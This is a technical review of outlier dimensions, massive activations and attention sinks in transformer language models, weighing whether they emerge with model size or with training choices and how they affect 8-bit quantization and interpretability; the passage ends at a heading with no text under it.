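# Outlier dimensions and massive activations in language models: whether they come with size, and what they do to interpretability methods

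## Background: the residual stream, its coordinates and three kinds of outlier

Transformer language models keep a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) they process. In many of these models, a few entries in the list are far larger than the rest. Some are large at almost every position in a text. Others are ordinary at nearly all positions but reach thousands of times the typical value at one or two, usually including the first.

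Engineers ran into these outliers when they tried to save memory by storing and multiplying a model's internal values as 8-bit integers, a practice known as quantization. One huge value stretches the scale so far that the ordinary values lose most of their precision. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) traced the failures of 8-bit inference to such outliers and reported that they become systematic at about 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The outliers also drew the attention of researchers who study the inner workings of models, because their mathematical picture of the transformer gave no reason for any single entry to stand out.

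### How a transformer carries information

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It first looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, where the width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and feed-forward blocks, each of which adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. One entry of the residual-stream vector is a coordinate, also called a "dimension", "channel" or "feature dimension" in the literature.

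In the pre-norm design, which most current models share, a block changes a token's vector h like this:

> h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

F is what the block computes. The block normalizes its input but not the output it adds to the stream, so the design doesn't limit how large a coordinate can grow. A later block can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate i by a gain gᵢ, which the model learns in training:

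> RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

Multiplying every entry of h by ten leaves the normalized vector unchanged, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves. A block's input therefore depends on the direction of h and hardly at all on its length.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vector of every token by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between the query of token t and the key of an earlier token j gives a score s(t, j) = q(t)·k(j) / √d_head, where d_head is the length of the query. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

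> a(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / [exp(s(t, 1)) + exp(s(t, 2)) + … + exp(s(t, t))]

The head averages the values v(j) with these weights to get its result for token t, and another matrix maps that result back into the residual stream. The weights for each token always sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to every token. The sum stops at t because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to.

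A feed-forward block treats each token on its own. In the version that the Llama family uses, with x for the normalized input, it computes

> F(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

The matrices W_gate and W_up each expand x to about three or four times its width. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) is a nonlinear function applied to each expanded entry separately. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_down brings the product back to width d. After the last block, a normalization and another matrix turn each vector into scores for the next token.

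### Why no coordinate ought to be special

Individual entries matter inside a feed-forward block because SiLU acts on them one at a time. But every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, which can mix coordinates in any way. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of coordinate axes along which a model's activations behave differently than they do along random directions.

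The argument goes as follows. Take any rotation R of the d-dimensional space, and ignore the gains for a moment. Replace every token's starting vector h by Rh. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation Rᵀ on the right. A rotation leaves the length of a vector alone, so RMSNorm(Rh) = R · RMSNorm(h). The reading matrix then undoes the rotation:

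> (W_in · Rᵀ) · (R · RMSNorm(h)) = W_in · RMSNorm(h)

The block receives the same input as before and computes the same result z. It writes R · W_out · z, so the new state of the stream is R(h + W_out · z), which is the original model's state rotated by R. The same holds for every later block, and at the final matrix Rᵀ cancels R again. The two models therefore give identical predictions for every text, even though their residual streams have different coordinates.

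*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states this invariance as a theorem and applies it to working models. It rotates each block's signal onto the directions in which the signal varies most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) relies on the same invariance and refines the choice of directions.

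If the coordinates are arbitrary, a feature (some property of the text that the model represents) should lie along an arbitrary direction. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so in a model with d coordinates, each squared entry of a random unit vector is 1/d on average, and a typical entry has size about 1/√d. A feature of size m therefore adds about m/√d to a typical coordinate. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, √d is about 36, so a feature of size 20 adds roughly 0.56. A randomly oriented feature would need a size above 700 to add 20 to a typical coordinate.

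Normalization complicates this in two ways. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation generally moves this direction, so the all-ones direction is special in a LayerNorm model, but it involves every coordinate equally and so favors none of them. The gains in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the more serious complication, because gᵢ scales only coordinate i.

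Neither exception matters much once a model is trained. Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the preceding write matrices and the gains into the following read matrices, and the normalization that remains commutes with any rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models to quantize them to 4 bits, absorbs the gains in the same way before rotating. During training, however, each gain is a separate parameter tied to one coordinate, so the axes can matter.

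The theorem shows that the architecture can express the same function in any rotated basis. Outliers on single coordinates are consistent with this. They contradict a further assumption, which the theorem does not imply, that training is equally likely to produce any of these equivalent versions.

### Kurtosis as a test

Counting values above a threshold is one way to detect a preferred basis, but somebody has to choose the threshold. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed kurtosis instead, a standard measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d coordinates x₁ to x_d of one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

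> kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of 3. A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale them, so features along random directions contribute approximately Gaussian entries. Sums of Gaussians are also Gaussian, so the kurtosis of the whole vector should be near 3. A kurtosis well above 3 means that the basis is privileged, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove the opposite, since features whose own strengths are Gaussian would also produce it.

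A single large entry can raise the kurtosis sharply. Suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates, where 1,279 are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last equals 20. The mean is close to zero. The squares sum to about 1,279 + 400 = 1,679, or 1.31 per coordinate. The fourth power of a unit Gaussian averages 3, so the fourth powers sum to about 3,837 + 160,000, or 128 per coordinate. The kurtosis is therefore about 128 / 1.31², or roughly 74. A random rotation keeps the vector's length the same but spreads the 20 across all coordinates, typically contributing about 0.56 in magnitude to each, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

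Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw this pattern in a real model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. The kurtosis of its activations was far above 3 across its layers, but almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values beyond 6 somewhere in the test text.

One weakness of kurtosis for comparing models is that it can grow with their width, d. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) analyse the same idealized case, one large coordinate plus Gaussian noise, and find that the kurtosis is of order d when the large coordinate dominates. They therefore expect larger models of a given architecture to have larger kurtosis, so a rise with model size may partly reflect the vectors having more coordinates.

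The other weakness is averaging over tokens. Suppose a single coordinate completely dominates the vector at one token in 1,024, giving that token a kurtosis near 1,278 (about the maximum at d = 1,280), while the other tokens each have a kurtosis of 3. The average is only about 4.2. An averaged kurtosis can therefore miss a gigantic value at one token, though it is good at revealing a coordinate that is large at most tokens.

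### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is unusually large at many tokens and in many layers. Later work usually borrows the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, which requires values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they counted up to 150,000 outlier values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all on at most seven coordinates.

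A massive activation is a single value, at one token and one coordinate. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define it loosely as having a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of the hidden state (here, the residual-stream values of all tokens at one layer). In LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, they found at most four massive activations in each hidden state of about 40,000 values. These were on coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2.

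Quantizing that whole state to integers from −127 to 127 with a single scale would make each step worth about 20.6, so every value below about 10.3 in magnitude would round to zero. The hundredth-largest value is 10.6, so all but about a hundred of the 40,000 values would become zero.

Massive activations also have consistent values across texts and most layers. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly at layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until layer 30. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The tokens that carry them depend on the model. In LLaMA2-13B, only the starting token does, while in Mixtral-8x7B, delimiters and words such as "and" and "of" do too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) calls a token with massive activations a spike token.

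An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The usual explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head finds nothing relevant. For example, a head that matches brackets must still distribute its attention when the text contains no brackets, and the first token is always available to receive it. In GPT2-Medium, a 350-million-parameter model, Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention, and the most attention of any token in 76% of the pairs of a head and a querying token.

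An attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights, so it has no coordinate of its own in the residual stream. But sinks and massive activations often fall on the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on these tokens from layer 3 on, right after the massive activations appear.

| | What is large | Tokens | Coordinates | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | One coordinate, again and again | Many (at least 6% by the 2022 criterion) | A few fixed ones | Many (at least 25% by the 2022 criterion) |
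| Massive activation | A single value | Very few: the first, sometimes delimiters or words of little meaning | A few fixed ones | Most middle layers, with an abrupt start and a fall near the end |
| Attention sink | The attention that a token receives | Usually the first, sometimes delimiters | None | Many heads, mostly after the earliest layers |

Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap between outlier dimensions and the coordinates of massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it met the 2022 criterion on more than 90 of 100 sequences, which gave 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model.

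Part of this result follows from the definitions. Two spike tokens in a sequence of 4,096 make up 0.05% of positions, far short of the 6% required, so massive activations alone could never qualify a coordinate as an outlier dimension. The test also shows that these coordinates are not large at enough of the remaining tokens to qualify. The same paper found the reverse in a vision model, MAE ViT-L, where coordinate 927 was uniformly large across all tokens and there were no massive activations.

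Two LLaMA2 models are limited evidence for a general rule, though, and GPT-2 seems to behave differently. Kaul and colleagues describe outlier coordinates in GPT2-Medium that are large at all positions and most extreme at the first token, which suggests that the two kinds of outlier share coordinates in this model. It is safer to conclude only that they can occur in different coordinates, as they do in LLaMA2.

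McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out that the absolute cut-offs for massive activations do not carry over to small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. They instead pick out the largest coordinate at the sink token. A study that applies the original cut-off to a small model can therefore wrongly report that massive activations are absent.

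Many later papers conflate the two phenomena. McClendon and colleagues themselves call massive activations the principal obstacle to low-precision inference, but cite the 2022 work on outlier dimensions as support. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) presents massive activations as a sharpened version of the earlier observation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) treats both under one heading, reports a maximum of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and refers to outlier dimensions when explaining the consequences. A maximum over all tokens does not distinguish the two, so it is useful to check how many tokens the "outliers" in a claim cover before applying that claim elsewhere.

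### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether size causes the outliers. For example, *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) finds the characteristic spike in Pythia-14M, a model almost 500 times smaller than the threshold near 6.7 billion parameters. The two findings do not contradict each other outright, because the paper concerns massive activations and the threshold concerns outlier dimensions.

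Given the rotation argument, why the outliers fall on single coordinates is a separate puzzle. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's parameters during training.

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether models need the outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues call massive activations indispensable, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changing the architecture can suppress them without making language modelling worse. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) calls this the artifact-versus-function debate and argues that massive activations serve a function.

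Arithmetic partly determines how much outliers distort the analysis of models. In the example above, the coordinate with value 20 accounts for 24% of the vector's squared length. If two such vectors share this entry but are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two directions agree, would be about 0.24. It would be close to zero if they had nothing in common.

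## The case that outlier dimensions emerge with size

The best-known evidence that outlier dimensions emerge with size is the 2022 work on 8-bit inference by Dettmers and colleagues. In language models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, the attention projections and feed-forward matrices hold 95% of the parameters. These are usually stored as 16-bit numbers, so storing them as 8-bit integers would halve the memory they need. Earlier researchers had tried this only on models with fewer than 350 million parameters, and the standard methods failed on larger ones.

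### How one large value spoils 8-bit arithmetic

The most common method is absmax quantization. It finds the largest magnitude M in a set of numbers and spaces the integers from −127 to 127 evenly between −M and M:

> step = M / 127
>
> stored integer = x / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

Multiplying the integer by the step gives back an approximation of x, with an error of up to half a step.

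If the largest entry in a token's vector is 60, a typical size for an outlier in the 13-billion-parameter model of the 2022 study, the step is 60 / 127, or about 0.47. An entry of 0.2 is less than half a step, so it rounds to zero. The other coordinates in these models usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5, and that range gets only 15 of the 255 available integers. If the largest entry were 3.5 instead, the step would be about 0.028, and 0.2 would become the integer 7, which converts back to 0.193.

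Zeropoint quantization reduces the damage by spreading the integers between the smallest and largest values. This helps because nearly all outliers are one-sided, meaning a given coordinate is always negative or always positive. For a vector that runs from −60 to 3.5, the step falls to 63.5 / 254 = 0.25, so an entry of 0.2 comes back as 0.25 instead of zero.

Another remedy is to use many scales. Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per token, and W the weight matrix. Each entry of the output is a sum over coordinates, y(t, j) = Σᵢ X(t, i) · W(i, j). Vector-wise quantization gives every row of X its own step p(t) and every column of W its own step r(j). With X₈ and W₈ for the stored integers, the output is

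> y(t, j) ≈ p(t) · r(j) · Σᵢ X₈(t, i) · W₈(i, j)

A huge value at one token now coarsens only that token's row. This contains a massive activation, but it does little against an outlier dimension, which is large in most rows and so gives most rows a coarse step. A separate step for each column of X would isolate the outlier, but it isn't possible because that step would depend on i, and only factors that depend on t or j alone can move outside the sum over i.

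Dettmers and colleagues therefore split the sum. They collect every coordinate that has at least one value above 6 into a set O and keep those columns in 16 bits:

> y(t, j) ≈ Σ(i in O) X(t, i) · W(i, j) + p(t) · r(j) · Σ(i not in O) X₈(t, i) · W₈(i, j)

This combination is called LLM.int8(). Models with up to 13 billion parameters never have more than seven outlier dimensions, so over 99.9% of the values still go through 8-bit multiplication. LLM.int8() cuts the memory for BLOOM-176B by a factor of 1.96, which lets the 176-billion-parameter model fit on a server with eight consumer graphics cards of 24 GB each.

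The main comparison uses five models that Meta trained with its fairseq software. These are their perplexities on C4, a collection of web text:

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Zeropoint, one scale | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
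| Absmax, one scale per token | 30.93 | 17.08 | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax, the 13B model performs worse than the 1.3B model. The 16-bit path restores its perplexity to 12.45, the same as at full precision. OPT is another Meta family, with models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. As OPT models grow, their accuracy on four reasoning and language tasks eventually falls to chance under ordinary vector-wise quantization, while LLM.int8() maintains 16-bit accuracy at every size.

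### Counting outlier dimensions from 117 million to 13 billion parameters

To see how the outliers vary with size, Dettmers and colleagues counted the coordinates that meet their criterion (magnitude 6, 25% of layers, 6% of token positions). They chose 6 because the loss of quality stops once every coordinate that large gets 16-bit treatment. They set the two percentages by tuning, so that exactly one coordinate would qualify in their smallest model. (They describe it as a 125-million-parameter model, but in their results the model with a single outlier is the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and the 125M fairseq model has two.)

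They looked at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward matrix, where the outliers occur. These inputs are already normalized, so a value of 60 here can't be compared directly with the raw residual-stream values above 2,000 in LLaMA2.

The ten models come from three codebases: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, the five fairseq models, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. The table lists them in order of perplexity. The last column gives the median value of the most common outlier.

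| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Share of layers | Share of tokens | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
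| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

The well-known threshold comes from the step between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of layers with outliers rises from 62% to 100% and the share of tokens from 28% to 75%. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives the starting points as 65% and 35%.) Dettmers and colleagues call this a phase shift from probabilistic outliers, which appear in some layers for some sequences, to systematic ones, which appear in the same coordinates throughout the model. The typical outlier also becomes much larger, which they consider the main reason 8-bit methods fail.

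### What happens when the outliers are removed

To test whether the few large coordinates matter to the model, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero. They first did this one layer at a time, just before the attention projections. The average weight that each attention head gave to the token it weighted most fell from about 40% to about 20%. They then zeroed the same coordinates throughout the model and let the effects accumulate. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, which would take a model from 12.45 to between 87 and 137. Zeroing seven random coordinates instead raised perplexity by 0.1%.

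The random coordinates are a weak control because their values are much smaller than the outliers. Most of the outliers are also one-sided, so setting one to zero removes a roughly constant amount from the input to every query and key. A model could depend on that constant even if it carried no information about the text.

The smallest model depends on its single outlier about as heavily as the largest depends on its seven, at least as measured by how much the top token's weight falls when they are removed. The weight falls from 45% to 19% in the 117M GPT-2 and from 37% to 16% in the 13B model. The drop is smallest in the 125M fairseq model, from 32% to 24%, and largest in GPT-J, from 55% to 10%.

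Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar dependence in Pythia-160M, one of a family of models that EleutherAI trained at many sizes on the same data. Zeroing six dominant activations reduced the model's next-token accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it at about 41%. Whatever happens near 6.7 billion parameters, much smaller models already rely on a few large coordinates.

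### Size or perplexity

Dettmers and colleagues also plot the share of affected layers against perplexity instead of parameter count, an analysis that gets much less attention than the threshold. The share rises smoothly and exponentially as perplexity falls, with no sudden shift. Perplexity falls as models grow, but it also depends on the amount and quality of the training data, so they conclude that size is probably one covariate among many. If the growth is smooth, researchers could use trends in smaller models to predict when systematic outliers will appear.

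The number of outlier dimensions is the best evidence for this view. When the models are ordered by improving perplexity, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7. They never fall, but they include ties, so the relationship isn't "strictly monotonic" as the paper claims. Ordering the models by size produces one reversal, because the 1.5B GPT-2 has two outlier dimensions and the smaller 1.3B fairseq model has four.

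That one reversal is the only evidence that perplexity predicts the count better than size does. Within the fairseq family, the count rises (2, 4, 5, 6, 7) and perplexity falls at every step in size, so comparing these models doesn't show which is the better predictor. The two models in the reversal also differ in codebase and training data, so a difference in training recipe could explain it just as well as a difference in model quality. The fairseq models trained partly on web text from the same broad source as C4, which may account for some of their advantage in perplexity on C4.

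The claim that outliers spread smoothly across layers and tokens as perplexity falls looks even weaker. As perplexity falls from 15.9 to 13.3, the share of layers affected goes from 64% to 52%, 62%, and then 100%, and the share of tokens goes from 47% to 18%, 28%, and then 75%. In the last step, the share of layers rises by 38 percentage points while perplexity falls by half a point, so the increase is steep relative to perplexity too. The smooth curve in the published plot is a spline, a flexible line fitted through ten points.

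### How firm is the threshold?

The jump from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters is a comparison between GPT-J and a fairseq model, which come from different organisations and differ in software and other details besides size. They have the same number of outlier dimensions and similar perplexities, but the typical outlier has a magnitude of 17 in GPT-J and 40 in the fairseq model. A 12% difference in parameters seems unlikely to explain that, especially since the 125M fairseq model, about a fiftieth of GPT-J's size, has a larger typical outlier than GPT-J, at 23.

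In the fairseq family, outliers appear in 52% of layers at 2.7 billion parameters and in 100% at 6.7 billion. There is no fairseq model between those sizes, so the transition could lie anywhere in that range and could be gradual or abrupt. The 6.7 billion figure is only the size of the first model after the transition. There is also only one model at each size, so the data don't show how much outliers would vary between training runs at the same size.

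A fixed cut-off can also make gradual growth look sudden. For example, if a coordinate's magnitude across ten layers runs from 3 to 12 in steps of 1, it reaches a cut-off of 6 in seven of them, or 70%. In a larger model where every value is twice as big, it reaches 6 in 100% of layers. In a smaller model where every value is half as big, it reaches 6 in only one layer, which is below the 25% minimum, so the coordinate isn't counted. Steady growth by a factor of four would appear as nothing, then 70%, then 100%. This can't be the whole explanation for the fairseq models, though, because the typical outlier grew from 16 to 40 between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

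The quantization results don't single out 6.7 billion parameters either. Plain absmax quantization raises perplexity by 4% at 1.3B, 5% at 2.7B, 10% at 6.7B and 53% at 13B, so the largest increase among these four comes one model after the jump in outliers. With absmax, the 6.7B model still has lower perplexity (14.59) than the 2.7B model (15.11), and only the 13B model does worse than smaller ones, although Dettmers and colleagues write that models beyond 2.7B do.

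The 125M model is the hardest to reconcile with a size threshold. Absmax quantization raises its perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76, by far the largest increase at any size. Its outliers are already large, with a quarter of the values in the most common outlier dimension below −40. Giving each token its own scale lowers the perplexity to 30.93, which reverses 92% of the increase, compared with only 39% at 13B.

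A likely reason is that the outliers affect 22% of tokens in the small model and 73% in the large one. Most tokens in the small model have no outlier in their row, so giving each token its own scale restores a fine quantization step for most of them. These comparisons are a little noisy, since per-token scales do slightly worse than a single scale at 1.3B and 2.7B for no obvious reason. But the 16-bit path supports the same interpretation. Adding it to vector-wise scaling lowers the 125M model's perplexity from 35.84 to 25.83, almost its full-precision value. Coordinates above 6 are therefore already a serious problem for 8-bit arithmetic at 125 million parameters, and within the family, greater size mainly increases the number of tokens and layers they affect.

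### Later measurements across sizes

The cleanest test of whether outlier dimensions emerge with size would apply one rule for identifying them to many sizes of one model family, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. Pythia is close to such a family. Fahradyan and colleagues examined Pythia models of several sizes and found unusually large values at every token. They report the same for the pretrained models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 families. They call these values massive activations, but values that recur at every token are closer to outlier dimensions.

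Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B already have such large values, although both are far below 6.7 billion parameters, which counts against a sharp threshold. However, Fahradyan and colleagues track the sum of the three largest values in each vector, so their result gives no number of outlier dimensions to compare with the 2022 count.

McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest coordinate at the sink token to the median coordinate there rises with size across Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The trend begins at about a hundredth of the supposed threshold size. However, the ratio covers only one token, and it can rise because the median falls. Kurtosis is similarly ambiguous, since Kaul and colleagues expect it to rise with width within one architecture.

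*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* covers newer families and compares the effect of size with that of other factors. In Qwen2.5, the largest activation anywhere in the model is 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters, 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. Most other families show the same upward trend, but in Gemma 2 the 9B model has a lower peak than the 2B model. Peaks vary far more between families than with size. At 27 billion parameters, the peak is about 1,850 in Qwen3.5 and 696,320 in Gemma 3, a ratio of more than 370, while going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters within Qwen2.5 multiplies the peak by less than four.

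The Gemma 3 models in this comparison were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), but the Qwen3.5 models were not. This difference probably matters little, since instruction tuning changed the peaks of Qwen2.5 by at most a factor of 1.4. A bigger limitation, noted in the paper, is that a maximum is not a test for outlier dimensions.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* reports an even starker contrast. Qwen2.5-1.5B peaks at around 8,000, while Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, both more than four times as large, peak at only 30 to 40. These figures depend heavily on which tokens are sampled, because leaving out the first token can remove the most extreme values. Still, the reported peaks do not increase with size across these three models.

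The number of outlier dimensions also varies widely between model families at similar sizes. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked all activation magnitudes in that layer over 50,000 text fragments and called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median magnitude fell in the top 1%. Unlike a fixed cut-off of 6, this criterion adapts to the scale of each model's activations. All eight models have outlier dimensions, but OPT-13B has 4, Gemma-9B 6, Llama-3-8B 12, Mistral-7B 28, Pythia-12B 36 and Qwen-14B 38.

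Their removal test gives equally uneven results. Zeroing the last-layer outliers lowers StableLM-12B's accuracy in predicting the next word by 19 percentage points and Qwen-14B's by 18, but OPT-13B's by only 0.2. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowers accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The small drop in OPT-13B doesn't contradict the 2022 removal test, which zeroed coordinates throughout the network. Most of the last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so many would fail the requirement to appear in 25% of layers. The study tested only one size per family, so it can't show whether the count grows with size. But it does show that a model of 13 billion parameters can have very few outlier dimensions and depend very little on them in its last layer.

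There is also some evidence that size is one of several covariates. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) compares three vision encoders (networks that turn images into vectors): CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each pretrained more extensively than the one before. The activations in their feed-forward blocks have heavier tails in each successive model. Chavan and colleagues attribute this to longer training, although CLIP and SigLIP also differ in their training objective. The result also concerns feed-forward activations, not the residual stream.

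None of these later comparisons uses the 2022 rule, so it is hard to say whether they confirm the original count. Researchers at Cohere did apply the rule unchanged in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), and they reported no outlier dimensions in any of their fully trained models.

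## The case that training choices decide, whatever the size

Some researchers conclude that outlier dimensions depend on how developers train a model, whatever its size. Models with roughly 100 million parameters depend on one or two extreme coordinates, while a 52-billion-parameter model trained by the AI company Cohere shows little sign of outliers, since it loses almost no performance under ordinary 8-bit quantization.

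### Outlier dimensions in BERT

The evidence from small models came before the work on 8-bit inference. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, examined BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT has a post-norm design, meaning that every layer ends with a LayerNorm and passes on a normalized vector. For coordinate i, the output is

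> yᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and the model learns the gain γᵢ and the bias βᵢ. Setting γᵢ and βᵢ to zero in every layer removes coordinate i from every layer's output.

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, at positions 308 and 381. Zeroing the gain and bias of both coordinates in all 12 layers changes 48 parameters, less than 0.0001% of the model. Doing so raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, which corresponds to raising perplexity from about 10 to 93. Zeroing two random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31.

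The damage depends on the outliers sharing a position across layers. Zeroing the 24 largest biases wherever they occurred, along with the matching gains, changed the same number of parameters but raised the loss only to 3.42. Zeroing the two outlier coordinates in the last layer alone had almost no effect.

Removing the outliers from BERT-base after it had been fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are also lowered its score by 44 points, from 88.8. Removing them before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points across nine measures, so fine-tuning can largely compensate for the missing coordinates. But this is weak evidence that BERT could do without them in general, since even a BERT with random weights learns these tasks fairly well.

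These coordinates resemble outlier dimensions more than massive activations, because they were abnormally large at up to 95% of tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, a sixtieth of the supposed threshold. However, BERT, like other post-norm models, produces its outliers partly through the gain and bias at the end of each layer, which pre-norm models don't have on the residual stream. BERT therefore shows that a small transformer can have outliers at most tokens, but not that a small pre-norm model will.

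The results for six BERT-type models also allow a rough comparison between size and training:

| Model | Layers | Parameters zeroed | Loss, intact | Loss, random coordinates zeroed | Loss, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 4 | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 12 | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
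| RoBERTa | 12 | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |

Removing the outliers does more damage in larger English BERT models, raising the loss by 0.67, 1.21, 2.23 and 3.21 from the smallest of the four to the largest. But the loss rises by 5.86 in RoBERTa and only 2.23 in BERT-base, which has essentially the same architecture. Facebook trained RoBERTa for longer and on more data. The gap between these two models is larger than the one between BERT-small and BERT-large. The comparison is only approximate, because Kovaleva and colleagues had to loosen their criterion to find the outliers in RoBERTa and BERT-large.

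Training also determines where the outliers fall. The researchers found that two published versions of BERT-base with the same configuration, one from Google and one from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, have outliers in different positions and with different signs.

To see when outliers appear, Kovaleva and colleagues trained their own BERT-medium on a collection of books and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The gains and biases of some coordinates began to diverge from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, around when the training loss began to fall. The researchers couldn't tell whether one caused the other. By the end of training, one of the 512 coordinates, number 417, met their criterion for an outlier. Google's published BERT-medium has two such coordinates, so the number of outliers can differ between training runs of the same architecture.

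GPT-2 provides similar evidence for pre-norm models that predict the next token. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the weights that write to the most important coordinate in the 770-million-parameter version, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. Disabling six coordinates multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

Small models have massive activations too. Sun, Chen and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models that have them only at the starting token. They also trained a small GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens, and it developed massive activations. Neither kind of outlier requires a large model or a very long training run.

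### Two models of the same size

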